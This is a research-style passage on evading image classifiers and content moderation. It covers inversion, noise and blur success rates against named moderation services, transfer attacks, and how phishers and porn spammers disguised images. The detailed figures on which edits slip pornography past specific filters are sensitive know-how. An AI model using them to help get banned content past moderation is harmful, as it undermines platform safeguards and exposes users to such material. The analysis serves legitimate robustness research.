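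Gaussian noise adds a random number, usually a small one, to every colour value. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels unchanged and turns the rest, chosen at random, black or white. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) explains that people can still see what a slightly noisy picture shows because human vision smooths out fine detail. Edge filters amplify fine detail. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 levels out of 255, averaging nine neighbouring pixels reduces it to about 3.3 levels, but one grid of the Sobel edge filter raises it to about 35. A network with similar filters therefore detects faint edges all over a noisy patch of smooth skin.

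This may also explain why random noise works better on networks than on the linear filter, where noise raises the total as often as it lowers it. Many networks set negative results to zero after each layer, so the false edges add up instead of cancelling and could push the picture towards labels for finely textured things. Hosseini and colleagues' examples fit this. With noise added, Google's service labelled a teapot "biology", and its labels for a gazelle became "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower".

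Salt-and-pepper noise can disturb much of a network's first layer by changing few pixels. ResNet-50's first layer processes the image in squares of seven by seven pixels. If one pixel in a hundred turned black or white, about 39% of those squares would contain at least one altered pixel.

The greyscale edit keeps each pixel's brightness and discards its colour, so the dark blue pixel (20, 30, 90) from the first section becomes (34, 34, 34). Channel reordering swaps the red, green and blue values, and could turn the same pixel into (90, 30, 20), a dark reddish brown. Outlines largely survive both edits, so people can still tell what the picture shows. A classifier that uses skin colour to detect nudity would lose that clue.

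Colour inversion also swaps light and dark, though a person still sees edges in the same places. An edge that gave 400 in one grid of the Sobel filter now gives −400, and a network that sets negative results to zero gets no response from that filter.

### What three moderation services let through

Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch. OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o, which can process both text and images. Amazon and Google do not publish enough about their designs to say what kind of model they use.

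To compare the three, the researchers drew 1,000 pornographic pictures at random from LSPD, a large research collection. They first submitted each picture unedited and kept only those that the service flagged. If $f$ is the service's verdict and $T$ is the edit, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(T) = \frac{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x : f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

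The symbol # means "the number of". This formula leaves out pictures that the service would have missed anyway, so a service doesn't look fragile merely because it is inaccurate. It also doesn't rely on the collection's labels, which may not match a company's policy.

The three colour edits have no adjustable strength, and each gives one result per picture:

| Edit | Amazon (962 pictures flagged at first) | Google (985) | OpenAI (912) |
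|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Channel reordering | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

Inversion got about 423 pictures past Amazon, 62 past Google and 74 past OpenAI. The difference between Google and OpenAI could be chance, but Amazon's count is clearly higher. Amazon's result is even more surprising because it returned no moderation labels at all for those pictures.

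Amazon's weakness to inversion seems more likely to come from the swap of light and dark than from the change in colour. The greyscale edit removes colour entirely and channel reordering makes it misleading, but neither swaps light and dark, and each got only 2 or 3% of pictures through.

An uploader could try all three edits on the same picture. Alecci and colleagues don't report the share of pictures that got through with at least one edit, but the table sets limits on it. For OpenAI, the share is at least 8.1%, if inversion worked on every picture that the other edits worked on, and at most 13.6%, if no picture got through with more than one edit. The same reasoning gives 6.3 to 8.2% for Google and 44.0 to 48.9% for Amazon.

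### How the audit measured similarity

The blurs and the two kinds of noise can be as strong as the attacker likes. At full strength they destroy the picture, so Alecci and colleagues limited these edits with MS-SSIM, the multi-scale structural similarity index, which Zhou Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik published in 2003. It compares small patches of the original, $x$, with the same patches of the edited picture, $y$. Each patch has a mean brightness $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ that measures its contrast, and a covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ that measures whether the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The index combines two comparisons:

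$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The first compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The program calculates $s$ at full size, halves the picture and calculates it again, usually for five sizes in all. It calculates $l$ only at the smallest size and multiplies the results together, with a weight $w_j$ for each size:

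$$\text{MS-SSIM} = l_M^{\,w_M} \prod_{j=1}^{M} s_j^{\,w_j}$$

Identical pictures score 1. Noise lowers the score most in smooth areas. If a patch has contrast $\sigma$ and the noise has standard deviation $n$, its score $s$ is about $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+n^2)$. With noise of 40 levels, this is 0.33 for a smooth patch with a contrast of 20 and 0.82 for a busy patch with a contrast of 60. Halving the picture's width and height averages pixels in groups of four, which halves the noise. If the smooth patch keeps its contrast, its score rises to 0.67. Noise therefore lowers the index less at the smaller sizes, much as grain in a print is less visible from farther away.

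For each picture and adjustable edit, Alecci and colleagues took the strongest tested version that still scored at or above a chosen limit, and counted a success only if that version passed. With a limit of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise got 45.53% of the flagged pictures past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. An attacker who also tried weaker versions would do at least as well, because a picture that fails at one strength may pass at a lower one.

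Nobody has shown that viewers stop recognising or caring about a pornographic picture when its MS-SSIM falls to 0.6. Alecci and colleagues did not ask people to rate the edited pictures, as Panebianco and colleagues did for query attacks. An inverted picture would fail any sensible limit on MS-SSIM, yet people easily recognise what it shows. Inverting a patch makes every place that was lighter than average darker than average by the same amount, so $\sigma_{xy}$ equals $-\sigma_x^2$ and $s$ is close to −1. The audit applies the limit only to adjustable edits, so salt-and-pepper noise had to meet it and inversion did not.

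### Other kinds of harmful content

Alecci and colleagues tested two more collections only on OpenAI's service, which is free to use. They used the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of *UnsafeBench*, which contains photographs and AI-generated pictures. Hateful Memes, which Meta released, contains pictures with text, and a meme's meaning may depend on both.

| | LSPD | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
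|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures submitted | 1,000 | 3,010 | 11,605 |
| Flagged without any edit | 91.2% | 23.4% | 11.5% |
| Passed after greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Passed after colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Passed after channel reordering | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

The success rates in the last three rows again count only pictures that OpenAI initially flagged. They are much higher for the two new collections. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm pictures got through most often, followed by sexual ones, and violent pictures got through least often at most of the similarity limits.

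Alecci and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the kind of content. That may be true, but the second row suggests another explanation. OpenAI flagged nearly all the pornography but only a small part of the other two collections. Many of the pictures it flagged in those two may have scored just above the threshold, so almost any edit could push them below it.

This is an inference, but the colour edits support it. Channel reordering is about 13 times as successful on UnsafeBench as on LSPD, while inversion is only about four times as successful. In both new collections, greyscale and channel reordering have nearly the same success rate even though they change the picture in different ways. We would expect this if roughly 15% of the flagged pictures were so close to the threshold that either edit could push them below it. OpenAI returns confidence scores, so researchers could check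 this against the scores of the unedited pictures. They could also save those pictures again without editing them and resubmit them, to measure how many verdicts change from re-saving alone. Alecci and colleagues do not report such a control.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its service detects hate and harassment only in text, but the researchers submitted each meme as a picture without a transcription. They left unsupported categories out of UnsafeBench for this reason but kept the memes. If the documentation is right, OpenAI flagged the 1,337 memes because they looked sexual, violent or related to self-harm, not because they were hateful. In that case, we can learn little from the results about hatred that arises from a combination of words and image.

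### When every picture changes at least once

In a test with no similarity limit, Alecci and colleagues applied each adjustable edit to the LSPD pictures at a series of strengths and recorded whether OpenAI's verdict ever changed from unsafe to safe. The verdict changed at least once for 86.0% of the flagged pictures with box blur, 89.1% with Gaussian blur, 99.6% with salt-and-pepper noise and 100% with Gaussian noise.

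These figures are a poor guide to how many useful pictures an attacker could get past the service. Salt-and-pepper noise succeeded on only 30.37% of the pictures when the researchers required an MS-SSIM of at least 0.6. Most of the remaining pictures probably passed only after the noise had damaged them more than that. A picture also counts as a success if it passed at one strength, even if the service flagged it at every other, so each strength gives the attacker another try.

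Among the pictures whose classification changed, the median change came at about 40% of the tested range for the two kinds of noise. Alecci and colleagues take this as a sign that low or moderate strengths are often enough, but the percentage depends on where they chose to end the range. Had they tested up to twice the strength, the same change would have come at about 20% of the range, and the picture would have been no easier to recognise.

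### Earlier tests of commercial services

The weakness is much older than the current services. In April 2017 Hosseini and colleagues added increasing amounts of salt-and-pepper noise to 100 ImageNet photographs until Google Cloud Vision returned completely different labels, and they succeeded with all 100. Noise also stopped the service from finding faces and reading text. The researchers warned that people could use noise to get banned pictures past a filter, but they tested only ordinary objects, faces and text.

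They also found that when they smoothed the noisy pictures with a filter before submitting them, Google returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that suitable preparation similarly restored the labels for rotated pictures.

Goodman and Wei (2019) report in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* that noise made the services of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai mislabel nearly all of 100 cat pictures, and Amazon's about half. This ranking is no longer a good guide, since Amazon was the weakest of the three services tested against inversion and salt-and-pepper noise in 2026, though on a different task. The 2019 rates also need correcting, because Goodman and Wei counted every picture whose top label was not "cat" as a failure, and Microsoft had failed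 to give that label to 42 of the 100 before any edit. Alecci and colleagues' formula avoids this mistake.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested moderation services from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft. They tried noise, greyscale, brightness changes and conversion to pure black and white, and reported 100% success against all five pornography detectors. They also ran a query attack that started from another picture and searched along the detector's decision boundary, changing only the part of the image that showed a person. It succeeded 36 to 80% of the time on the four services where they tried it.

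The ordinary edits therefore beat a more sophisticated attack on real moderation systems, although the comparison was not quite fair because the query attack had to leave the background unchanged, while an ordinary edit could alter the whole picture. Li and colleagues describe 100% as the rate that image processing "can reach", and they set the strength of each edit by judging for themselves whether the picture was still visible. The comparison does not show how well a gradient attack would have done.

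### The missing comparison with gradients

The 2026 audit has no such baseline either. Nobody outside the three companies has the weights of their services, so the researchers could not compute exact gradients, but they could have attacked a substitute model and submitted the resulting images to the services. Without this test, the audit shows that ordinary edits often work, but not that they work better than gradient-based attacks.

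For *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues assembled the collection that the audit later used and tested eight safety classifiers. They compared Gaussian noise with three gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on open models, but had to leave out GPT-4V because its gradients were not available. They limited changes to each pixel to 0.01 of the brightness range, about 2.5 levels out of 255. Such a small limit favours gradient attacks. The test is useful for studying an attacker whose changes must be invisible, but not for studying the uploader.

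For the uploader, a fair test would hold both kinds of attack to the audit's loose limit, an MS-SSIM of 0.6. Wang and colleagues' tests limited changes to 16 levels. A change of that size, unrelated to the picture, would give a full-size comparison $s$ of about 0.76 for the smooth patch in the earlier example and 0.97 for the busy one. A gradient attacker could therefore often exceed 16 levels and still meet the audit's limit, and would probably fool more classifiers by doing so.

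Qu and colleagues also point to ordinary edits that the audit did not try. Some classifiers often misjudged images made of smaller pictures arranged in a grid, and several missed nudity in artistic styles. The audit's seven edits are only a sample of the possible ones, so the best result among them is a lower limit on what ordinary editing can achieve.

### The DUMB experiments

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison between ordinary edits and substitute attacks. DUMB stands for three things an attacker may get wrong when building a substitute: the source of the training pictures (dataset source), the design of the network (model architecture) and the proportion of each class in the training set (balance). Each can match the target or not, which gives eight cases.

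| Case | Same source of pictures? | Same architecture? | Same class balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | No | No |

The researchers collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they trained 24 networks, one for each combination of two search engines, three architectures and four class balances. They then altered pictures using each network as the source and tested them on every network for the same task. Including the ordinary edits, they ran 12,960 tests, each usually on 300 pictures that the source network had classified correctly.

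They used seven attacks they call "mathematical" and six they call "non-mathematical". The mathematical attacks include FGSM, PGD and TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM designed to transfer to other models by making the change work even if the picture shifts slightly. The non-mathematical attacks are box blur, Gaussian noise, greyscale, inversion, salt-and-pepper noise and a black square drawn near the middle of the picture.

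Comparing every ordinary edit with every substitute attack gives 42 comparisons in each of the eight cases, or 336 for each task. The substitute attacks usually did better. The ordinary edits came out ahead in 79 comparisons with bicycles and motorbikes (24%), 81 with cats and dogs (24%) and 101 with men and women (30%). TI-FGSM generally beat the ordinary edits, and on the pictures of men and women it fooled nearly every target in four of the eight cases.

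The edits won most often in cases 3, 4, 7 and 8, where the attacker had the wrong architecture. They won at most 47%, 48% and 60% of the 168 contests in those cases, assuming all their wins came from there. A substitute with the wrong architecture loses much of its advantage, which matters because an outsider rarely knows what architecture a commercial filter uses.

Several features of the experiment make the percentages hard to interpret. The mathematical group includes the Square Attack, which uses no gradient, so some of the edits' wins may not be over gradient-based attacks. The black square was the most effective edit, but it changed the pictures most and may have hidden what they showed. The researchers set the strength of the adjustable attacks partly by how well they worked, while keeping average similarity at 0.4 or higher on SSIM, the single-scale version of MS-SSIM. The edits therefore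 don't fully represent what an attacker with no model to test on could do. Counting contests also gives weak and strong methods equal weight, while a sensible attacker would pick the best available. In 2023, that was usually TI-FGSM for someone with a decent substitute model, and Wang and colleagues' results show that newer methods transfer much better between architectures than older ones.

On the other hand, the tasks in the DUMB experiments put ordinary edits at a disadvantage. A classifier that must choose between "cat" and "dog" has to give one of these labels even to an unrecognizable picture. If it labels every such picture "dog", it is wrong only about the cats, which make up half of the test set. A moderation filter is likely to label an unrecognizable picture safe, which is what the uploader wants. Making pictures unrecognizable therefore succeeds about 50% of the time in the DUMB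 experiments, but could succeed close to 100% of the time against a filter, as it did in the audit's noise tests without a similarity limit.

The researchers write that simple edits generally seem ineffective against their networks, but a few lines later they call them "solid offensive black-box techniques". These conclusions are hard to reconcile, though both are defensible. The first describes the average success rate, and the second seems to rest on the contests in which an edit beat a substitute attack. Only the second obviously suits a slogan about real attackers. The section on defences covers a later study by some of the same researchers, which extended the experiments to networks with adversarial training.

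### Rotations and shifts

Gradients do worse than simple trial and error at finding small rotations and shifts that fool a classifier, even when the attacker has the target's weights. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studied rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width or height. Only three numbers describe such an edit: the angle, the sideways shift and the vertical shift.

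They searched for the most damaging combination in three ways. The gradient attack started from random values of the three numbers and took 200 steps in the direction that raised the loss. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 in total. The third search, which took the least computation, tried ten random combinations and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the share of pictures that each network still classified correctly.

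| Pictures | Unchanged | One random edit | Worst of ten random edits | Gradient attack | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as a single random rotation and shift, and ten random tries did much more. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. A picture might fool the network at one angle, fail at a slightly larger one and fool it again at a larger one still. The gradient only shows which way is uphill from the current angle and shift, so the attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there.

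Gradient attacks on individual pixels succeed against the same networks. An image has more than 100,000 colour values to change, so some small change nearly always raises the loss further. Trying every combination is impossible, since even two options per value would give $2^{150528}$ pictures. Only three numbers set a rotation and shift, so a gradient attack may get stuck, but 775 trials cover the possibilities fairly well. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts, and reports that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more.

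Cutting off the corners of the pictures could have caused part of the effect. To check, Engstrom and colleagues put the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on them. Grid search still reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 73.6% to 15.4%.

Choosing the worst of several rotations requires the target model's outputs, so both the grid search and the ten random tries belong under $A(x, f)$. Only the single random rotation uses the picture alone, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 13 points. The ten tries are still close to what a patient person might do by hand. The attacker can prepare all ten pictures before submitting any, whereas SimBA uses each output to choose the next picture.

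### Accidental damage and deliberate choice

Blur and noise also occur by accident, when a camera moves or the light is poor. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure how well classifiers work on images damaged in such ways. It contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. These include several blurs, three kinds of noise, snow, fog and JPEG compression.

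They distinguish between two quantities that people often call "robustness":

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right)$$

The expression on the left is the classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$, weighted by how often each occurs. The one on the right is its accuracy under the worst small change $\delta$ within a budget $b$. An uploader who uses ordinary edits chooses from a short list and keeps using an edit that works. Neither expression describes this, because the uploader is not picking edits at random or searching through every possible change to the pixels. For a single fixed edit, the relevant figure is the classifier's accuracy on that edit, which can be low even when the average is high.

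ImageNet-C also includes none of the audit's three colour edits, since cameras do not accidentally produce effects such as colour inversion. A service could therefore do well on the benchmark and still have the same problem with inverted images as Amazon's.

Image classifiers improved less on corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks with AlexNet, an influential design from 2012, by dividing each network's total error on a corruption by AlexNet's and averaging over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs, but only 23% fewer on corrupted ones by this measure. They found almost no improvement in how much the error rose when pictures were corrupted. These 2019 results are for older networks and don't directly measure how the services of 2026 perform.

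Later researchers have objected that ImageNet-C makes classifiers look weaker than they would be in many applications. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes their objection that the benchmark treats a model as having no prior knowledge of a corruption "even if it encounters the same corruption multiple times". A platform that keeps receiving inverted pictures can learn from them. Inverting a picture a second time also restores the original exactly, so a platform could have its filter check each upload both as it arrives and inverted. This would double the number of checks, and it would not help against blur or greyscale, which permanently discard some of the picture's information.

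## What attackers have been found doing

Two large studies have examined pictures that criminals put online, one covering phishing pages from 2022 and the other pornographic adverts from 2018. The investigators found edits that anyone could see, such as blurred logos and noisy photographs, but no sign that the attackers had used gradients. However, the investigators looked for such signs much more carefully in one study than in the other, and people have certainly used gradients elsewhere.

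### Phishing pages that a detector doubted

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's login page to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages that had confused a security company's commercial detector. The detector runs several image classifiers on each page. One identifies the logo, another compares the page's appearance with that of known pages, and another detects forms to fill in. Together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The company blocks or allows pages with clear scores and sends doubtful cases to its analysts, whose decisions help improve the detector.

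In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The study covered only imitations of the 40 web domains that phishers copied most. Two of the researchers looked through the uncertain screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after viewing about 4,600 screenshots. Differences from the detector's training data were enough to explain its uncertainty about the rest. For example, some showed a company's new logo, and others copied sites such as Netflix that keep changing their backgrounds.

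The researchers then examined the 100 candidates in depth and counted the tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
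| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 uses because a page could use several tactics. Cropping, masking, stretching and blurring together account for 57 of them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe these four as the most prevalent attacks, but that is true only of the group, since masking was the rarest tactic. In another 41 uses, the phisher left out or replaced the name or logo, which is more a change to the page's design than an edit to a picture. Six pages had neither a name nor a logo.

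Many of these tactics work against optical character recognition (OCR), the software that reads text in images. If the detector can't read the name in a logo, it may not identify which company the page imitates. A visitor who expects a particular login page can still recognise a blurred logo, and may not notice that "Password" is misspelled as "Passwrd".

Some of the tactics may not have been deliberate. The screenshots show what confused the detector, but not whether the phisher knew it would. For example, a phisher who copies a small logo from a search engine and enlarges it gets a blurry logo, even without meaning to deceive any software.

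### Pages that the sample would miss

The study included only pages that the detector marked as uncertain. A page that fooled the detector into a confident "benign" label would never have reached the analysts. Suppose the detector worked like the linear filter from the first section and marked a page as uncertain when its probability was between 30% and 70%. The change in that example lowered a picture's probability from 95% to 5%, past the uncertain range. The same change would have left a page within that range only if the page had started between about 99.4% and 99.9%.

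A phisher who used a substitute model would have had less control over the score. Some attempts would have moved it only part of the way, and those pages should have turned up among the 9,174. The sample is therefore better evidence against widespread, clumsy use of gradients than against a few attackers who used them well.

Inspection by eye can miss gradient-based attacks, because nobody can see a change of one or two brightness levels in a screenshot. However, a page altered in this way would have looked like a familiar login page that the detector doubted for no visible reason. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the pages they discarded were clearly unlike the training data, so few of those pages are likely to have been altered this way. If the researchers would have recognised every gradient-made page, and the half they inspected was typical, finding none in 4,600 would put the share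 below about 0.07% with 95% confidence, or about six of the 9,174 pages. If they would have overlooked such pages, the count can't be used to estimate how many there were.

Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of the 100 pages, so readers can check how they classified the tactics. To check for small optimised changes, readers would also need the detector or a good guess at the substitute model the phisher used.

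Their main argument for ordinary editing is that it works and takes less computation. Saving computation is a weak reason, since a ten-step attack on one picture takes seconds on a modern graphics processor. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave a better reason in a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said the expense lies in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious watermark. That expense could well put off a phisher who already gets results by blurring a logo. But somebody only has to build such a tool once, and AI coding assistants have probably made that cheaper since 2022.

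### Pornographic adverts on Tieba and Weibo

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied spammers much like the uploader in our running example. The spammers posted pornographic pictures on two Chinese platforms that banned explicit content, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. The pictures advertised things such as sex apps and gambling sites, and carried a web address, an account name or a QR code.

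The researchers collected 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018 and searched them with a program they called Malèna:

1. It kept only pictures that contained text or a QR code, because an advert needs a way for customers to respond.
2. It found each person in the picture, cut out that region and marked which pixels belonged to the person.
3. It ran a new pornography classifier on each region. An advertiser has to leave something recognisable to attract customers, so at least one region was likely to be fairly clear.
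4. It submitted the remaining pictures to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and reported those that at least one detector missed.

Malèna reported 4,353 pictures, or about one in 930. Yuan and colleagues sorted the methods of disguise into seven groups:

| Method | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
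| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 160 | 3.7% |
| Texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 46 | 1.0% |

Many pictures combined methods, and 816 used at least three. One partly transparent picture showed different content depending on whether the browser displayed it on white or black. Of the 1,430 QR codes, 595 were unreadable to ZBar, a common open-source reader, but still worked in WeChat, the app the customers used.

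Noise and blur also worked well against moderation services in the 2026 audit, but colour changes are rarer in practice than the audit might suggest. Inversion got 44% of pornographic pictures past Amazon's service, yet Yuan and colleagues list only greyscale, a single tint and shifted hues as colour changes. This may be because spammers use the pictures as adverts, and a photographic negative makes a poor advert even though it is still recognisable as pornography.

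The four detectors each caught between about 28% and 40% of the adverts, and 35.6% got past all of them. These figures make the detectors look worse than they were, because Malèna discarded every picture that all four caught, which removed the adverts that were easiest to detect. Any harmless picture that Malèna reported by mistake, such as a photograph of an athlete, would also have counted as a successful evasion when the detectors correctly let it through. In a test on 500 pictures, 9% of Malèna's reports were false alarms. If the same was true of the 4,353 pictures and all the false alarms passed all four detectors, about 29% of the real adverts would have done so too.

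The disguises alone probably didn't keep the spammers operating. They used 3,080 accounts on Tieba, and Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of them by the end of August 2018, but on Weibo 399 of the 472 accounts were still active. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 pictures, of which 1,238 were differently edited versions of the same image. Varying the edits may also have helped the spammers evade platforms that compare uploads with stored fingerprints of banned pictures, a check that is separate from the nudity classifier.

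These results may not apply to other countries. Yuan and colleagues found only six such adverts among 80,000 images from popular posts on Twitter, a rate about 14 times lower. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives spammers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### A search for gradient attacks among the adverts

Yuan and colleagues also searched the adverts for the kind of adversarial example common in the research literature, a high-quality picture that has hardly been changed but gets past all four detectors. They found none there, and none among pictures without promotional text.

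Yuan and colleagues ran a control test, which the phishing study lacks, to check whether Malèna could detect gradient-based adversarial examples. They made 200 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for a very small change that still causes an error. They computed the gradients on Yahoo's detector, whose weights Yahoo had already made public. Yahoo's detector classified all 200 pictures as harmless, but Malèna caught 196. The spammers could have run the same attack on the same public model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the spammers probably relied on a fixed set of edits instead.

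This is the best evidence available that real uploaders did not use gradients, but the search could have missed some who did. It required a picture to get past all four detectors. A spammer who computed gradients on Yahoo's model might have fooled that model but not the other three, especially with an attack that stops just beyond the decision boundary. The search also required the change to be almost invisible, which a spammer doesn't need. PGD with a large perturbation budget produces visible noise, and 2,130 of the adverts contained noise. Nobody can tell by looking whether that noise was random or optimised.

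If many spammers had attacked Yahoo's public model, we would expect it to miss more of their pictures than the other detectors did. It caught 39.7%, the highest rate of the four. This is evidence against widespread use of gradients from Yahoo's model, but spammers could still have computed gradients on a substitute that resembled the platforms' own filters.

### Image spam and text in pictures

People were disguising images to defeat software long before modern neural networks. In the mid-2000s, email filters classified messages mainly by their words, so spammers put the words into a picture, where a word-based classifier could not read them however well it had been trained. When filters began to use OCR, spammers added speckles, wavy lettering and coloured backgrounds. They also changed each copy slightly so that filters could not match it to a stored fingerprint. Spammers did not need the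 filter's gradient for any of these changes.

Apruzzese and colleagues note that phishers have used tricks against OCR for decades. The blurred and stretched logos of 2022 are a recent example. The adverts on Tieba and Weibo used similar tricks, with hollow, handwritten or half-transparent lettering. Their text also used substitutions that human readers would understand. Yuan and colleagues found 18 adverts that called the messaging service QQ "penguin", after its logo.

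Social network users may do something similar with no criminal purpose. In the DUMB paper, Alecci and colleagues cite *Captcha Attack*, which found Instagram pictures with text that could defeat the OCR used in automatic moderation. They call these "potential" adversarial samples, which is sensible, since a person may choose ornate lettering simply because they like it.

### What incident records contain

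In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures that then held more than 1,600 reports. The word "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A journalist writing about pornography that got past a filter would probably use neither term, so the search could miss relevant reports.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government, runs a more specialised catalogue called ATLAS. It had 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) and 42 in the version released that November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). MITRE (2026) describes faster reporting of new incidents and credits its Secure AI project with more than 20 new case studies and a move to monthly releases.

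A case study can describe either an incident or an exercise, so the total is not a count of crimes. iProov (2025), a company that sells identity checks, describes one of the exercises, in which its own security team collected facial images, made deepfakes from them and used a virtual camera to get past a mobile identity check.

Since September 2025, MITRE ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades help separate research results from real attacks, but each grade applies to a whole technique. A broad technique such as evading a model could therefore count as "realized" after one incident, even if nobody computed a gradient.

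Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and asked whether each involved actual malice. By their classification, three were purely academic demonstrations and three were weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the organisation concerned. Of the other two, one was Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results, and Raff and colleagues note that neither side needed machine learning for this. The other was a fraud against a Chinese tax office, the only one of the eight cases in which criminals are known to have deceived a model for gain.

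We can't use this sample to compare gradients with ordinary edits, because Raff and colleagues excluded ATLAS cases in which people carried out the attack entirely by hand. This could exclude the kind of editing found in the phishing study. They also left out cases with no detailed account outside ATLAS.

### Fraud against identity checks

In the tax-office case, the criminals stole photographs of other people and turned them into videos in which the faces moved as the system required. They fed the videos to the face-recognition service through a virtual camera app, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry. The criminals passed as the people in the photographs and used this access to send fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million.

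MITRE calls this an adversarial attack, but it differs from the attacks in this literature because the face-recognition model correctly identified the face it was shown. The attack instead defeated the check that a live person was in front of the camera. Deepfake programs are neural networks, so their developers used gradients to train them, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone used the gradient of the tax office's system.

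Criminals can now get such tools ready-made. In another ATLAS case, PromptRiskDB describes a fraudster who used a program called ProKYC to make a video selfie matching the face on an identity document. The program then replaced the camera feed with the video. KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity check that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run on new clients. ProKYC packages a technically difficult deception for others to use. Someone could do the same with a gradient attack, but I know of no documented case of this against an image classifier.

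### Why the records are thin

Successful evasions often go unreported, since a platform may never learn that its filter passed a banned picture if nobody complains. Platforms usually treat the attempts they do catch as routine. Baidu removed thousands of spam accounts in 2018, but a company has little reason to publish each removal as an AI incident. A detailed report would also embarrass the company and teach other attackers what works.

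These gaps affect ordinary edits as well as gradient attacks. Yuan and colleagues found thousands of disguised adverts on two platforms in a few months, while the search of the AI Incident Database returned at most eight results. If the database omits most cases of a practice known to be common, the absence of gradient attacks from it is very weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

### NeuralHash

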